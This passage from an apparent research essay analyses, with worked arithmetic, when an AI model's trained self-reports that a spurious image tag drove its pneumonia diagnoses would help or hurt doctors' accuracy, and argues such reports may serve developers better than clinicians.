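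If the true statement does help, an imperfect self-report will capture only part of the benefit, and its false alarms will do some harm. Suppose the tag causes an error in 20% of cases and the advice is right in the rest. Doctors correct 30% of the errors with advice alone and 70% with the true statement, which otherwise changes nothing. The ceiling is then 0.20 × 40, or 8 percentage points of overall accuracy. Now suppose the trained self-report identifies the tag in 80% of those errors, but also blames it in 10% of the other cases, where this makes doctors 30 points less accurate. The net gain is

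0.20 × 0.80 × 40 − 0.80 × 0.10 × 30 = 4 points.

If the tag caused errors in only 5% of cases, the same self-report would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points (0.05 × 0.80 × 40 − 0.95 × 0.10 × 30). The gains and losses would cancel out if the tag caused errors in about 8.6% of cases. An experiment with many planted errors would therefore make self-reports look more useful than they would be in a hospital where such errors are rare.

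A true explanation can still lower accuracy when the tag happens to lead the model to the right answer. Suppose a doctor ignores the model's advice when she learns that the tag decided the diagnosis, and is right 70% of the time on her own. Without the explanation, suppose she would be right in 30% of cases where the tag led to a wrong diagnosis and 90% of cases where it led to a correct one. The explanation then raises her accuracy by 40 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 20 in the second, so it improves her decisions overall only if more than a third of the diagnoses that depend on the tag are wrong. A court might want the true explanation even if it lowers accuracy. A judge who learns that a bail recommendation depended on the defendant's postcode may have to disregard it, however accurate such recommendations are on average.

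In a yes-or-no task, a doctor who reads the true statement that the tag decided the answer can also infer that the model would otherwise have reported no pneumonia. To find out whether the reason itself helps, the researchers could add a sixth group that sees the model's answers with and without the tag but is not told why they differ.

Even if this experiment succeeded, people who would rather change the model would have a strong objection. Cropping the tag out of the images would remove the errors it caused, so a hospital that knew about the tag should do that instead of warning its doctors. Self-reports would be most valuable for flaws that nobody has found yet, and the doctor may not be the best person to read them. A doctor who saw one report blaming a tag could easily dismiss it as a glitch, but a developer who saw the same tag in 300 out of 3,000 reports would have good reason to test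 the model without it.
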